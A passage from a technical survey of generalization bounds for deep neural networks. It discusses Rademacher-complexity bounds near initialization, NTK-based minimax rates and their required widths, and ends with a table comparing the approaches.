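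The proof still uses Rademacher complexity, but only for networks in a small ball around a reference point near the initial weights. Up to logarithmic factors, the complexity R of this class is of order D/√n, where D is the ball's radius in Frobenius norm. The faster rate comes from the low training loss. For a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, the main terms in the bound on the gap are R² and R times the square root of the training loss, so only R² matters when the training loss is close to zero.

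The theorem requires a width far beyond that of any real network. Ignoring logarithms, the required width is of order n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸, which is about 4 × 10²⁵ for 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, three hidden layers and γ = 0.1. (The conference version of the theorem omitted the factor n³.) In experiments with two-layer networks of width 128 on a noisy version of the XOR problem, Li and colleagues found a test error of about 0.15·d²/n, consistent with the theorem's dependence on n and d. The rate may therefore hold for much narrower networks than the proof covers.

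The requirement that the weights stay close to their initial values could matter more in practice. In Nagarajan and Kolter's networks, the distance from those values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. If D grows at that rate, D²/n falls only as n^(−0.2).

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, analyse regression using networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. They prove that the network's predictions stay close to those of gradient descent with the NTK of an infinitely wide network, for which optimal rates are already known. The excess risk is of order n^(−2s/(2s + c)) whenever 2s + c > 1, where s measures the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel and c (between 0 and 1) measures the kernel's capacity. This is the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors.

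For s = 1/2 and c = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2). The required width is then of order d·n^2.5 for gradient descent and d·n³ for SGD, both multiplied by a constant to the power L. With 1,000 examples, n^2.5 alone is about 32 million. The theorem does not cover the ReLU.

The next table compares the approaches with the Frobenius bounds.

| Approach | Main requirement | Prediction about the gap | Numerical results |
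|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms | Small norm product relative to the margin | Grows with the norms, weakly with depth, not with width | Vacuous for most deep networks |
| Parameter count | Far more examples than parameters | Grows with width and depth, not with the size of the weights | 0.18 for 121 parameters and a million examples |
| Short description or PAC-Bayes | An accurate network that is compressible or tolerates noise | Shrinks as the description gets shorter | Error of at most 2.3% on MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10, for noisy networks |
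| Gradient descent near the start | Enormous width and separable data (for classification) | Falls as 1/n for classification | Rates only |
| Held-out test | Labelled examples not used in training | None | Within about 0.6 percentage points of the test error on CIFAR-10 |
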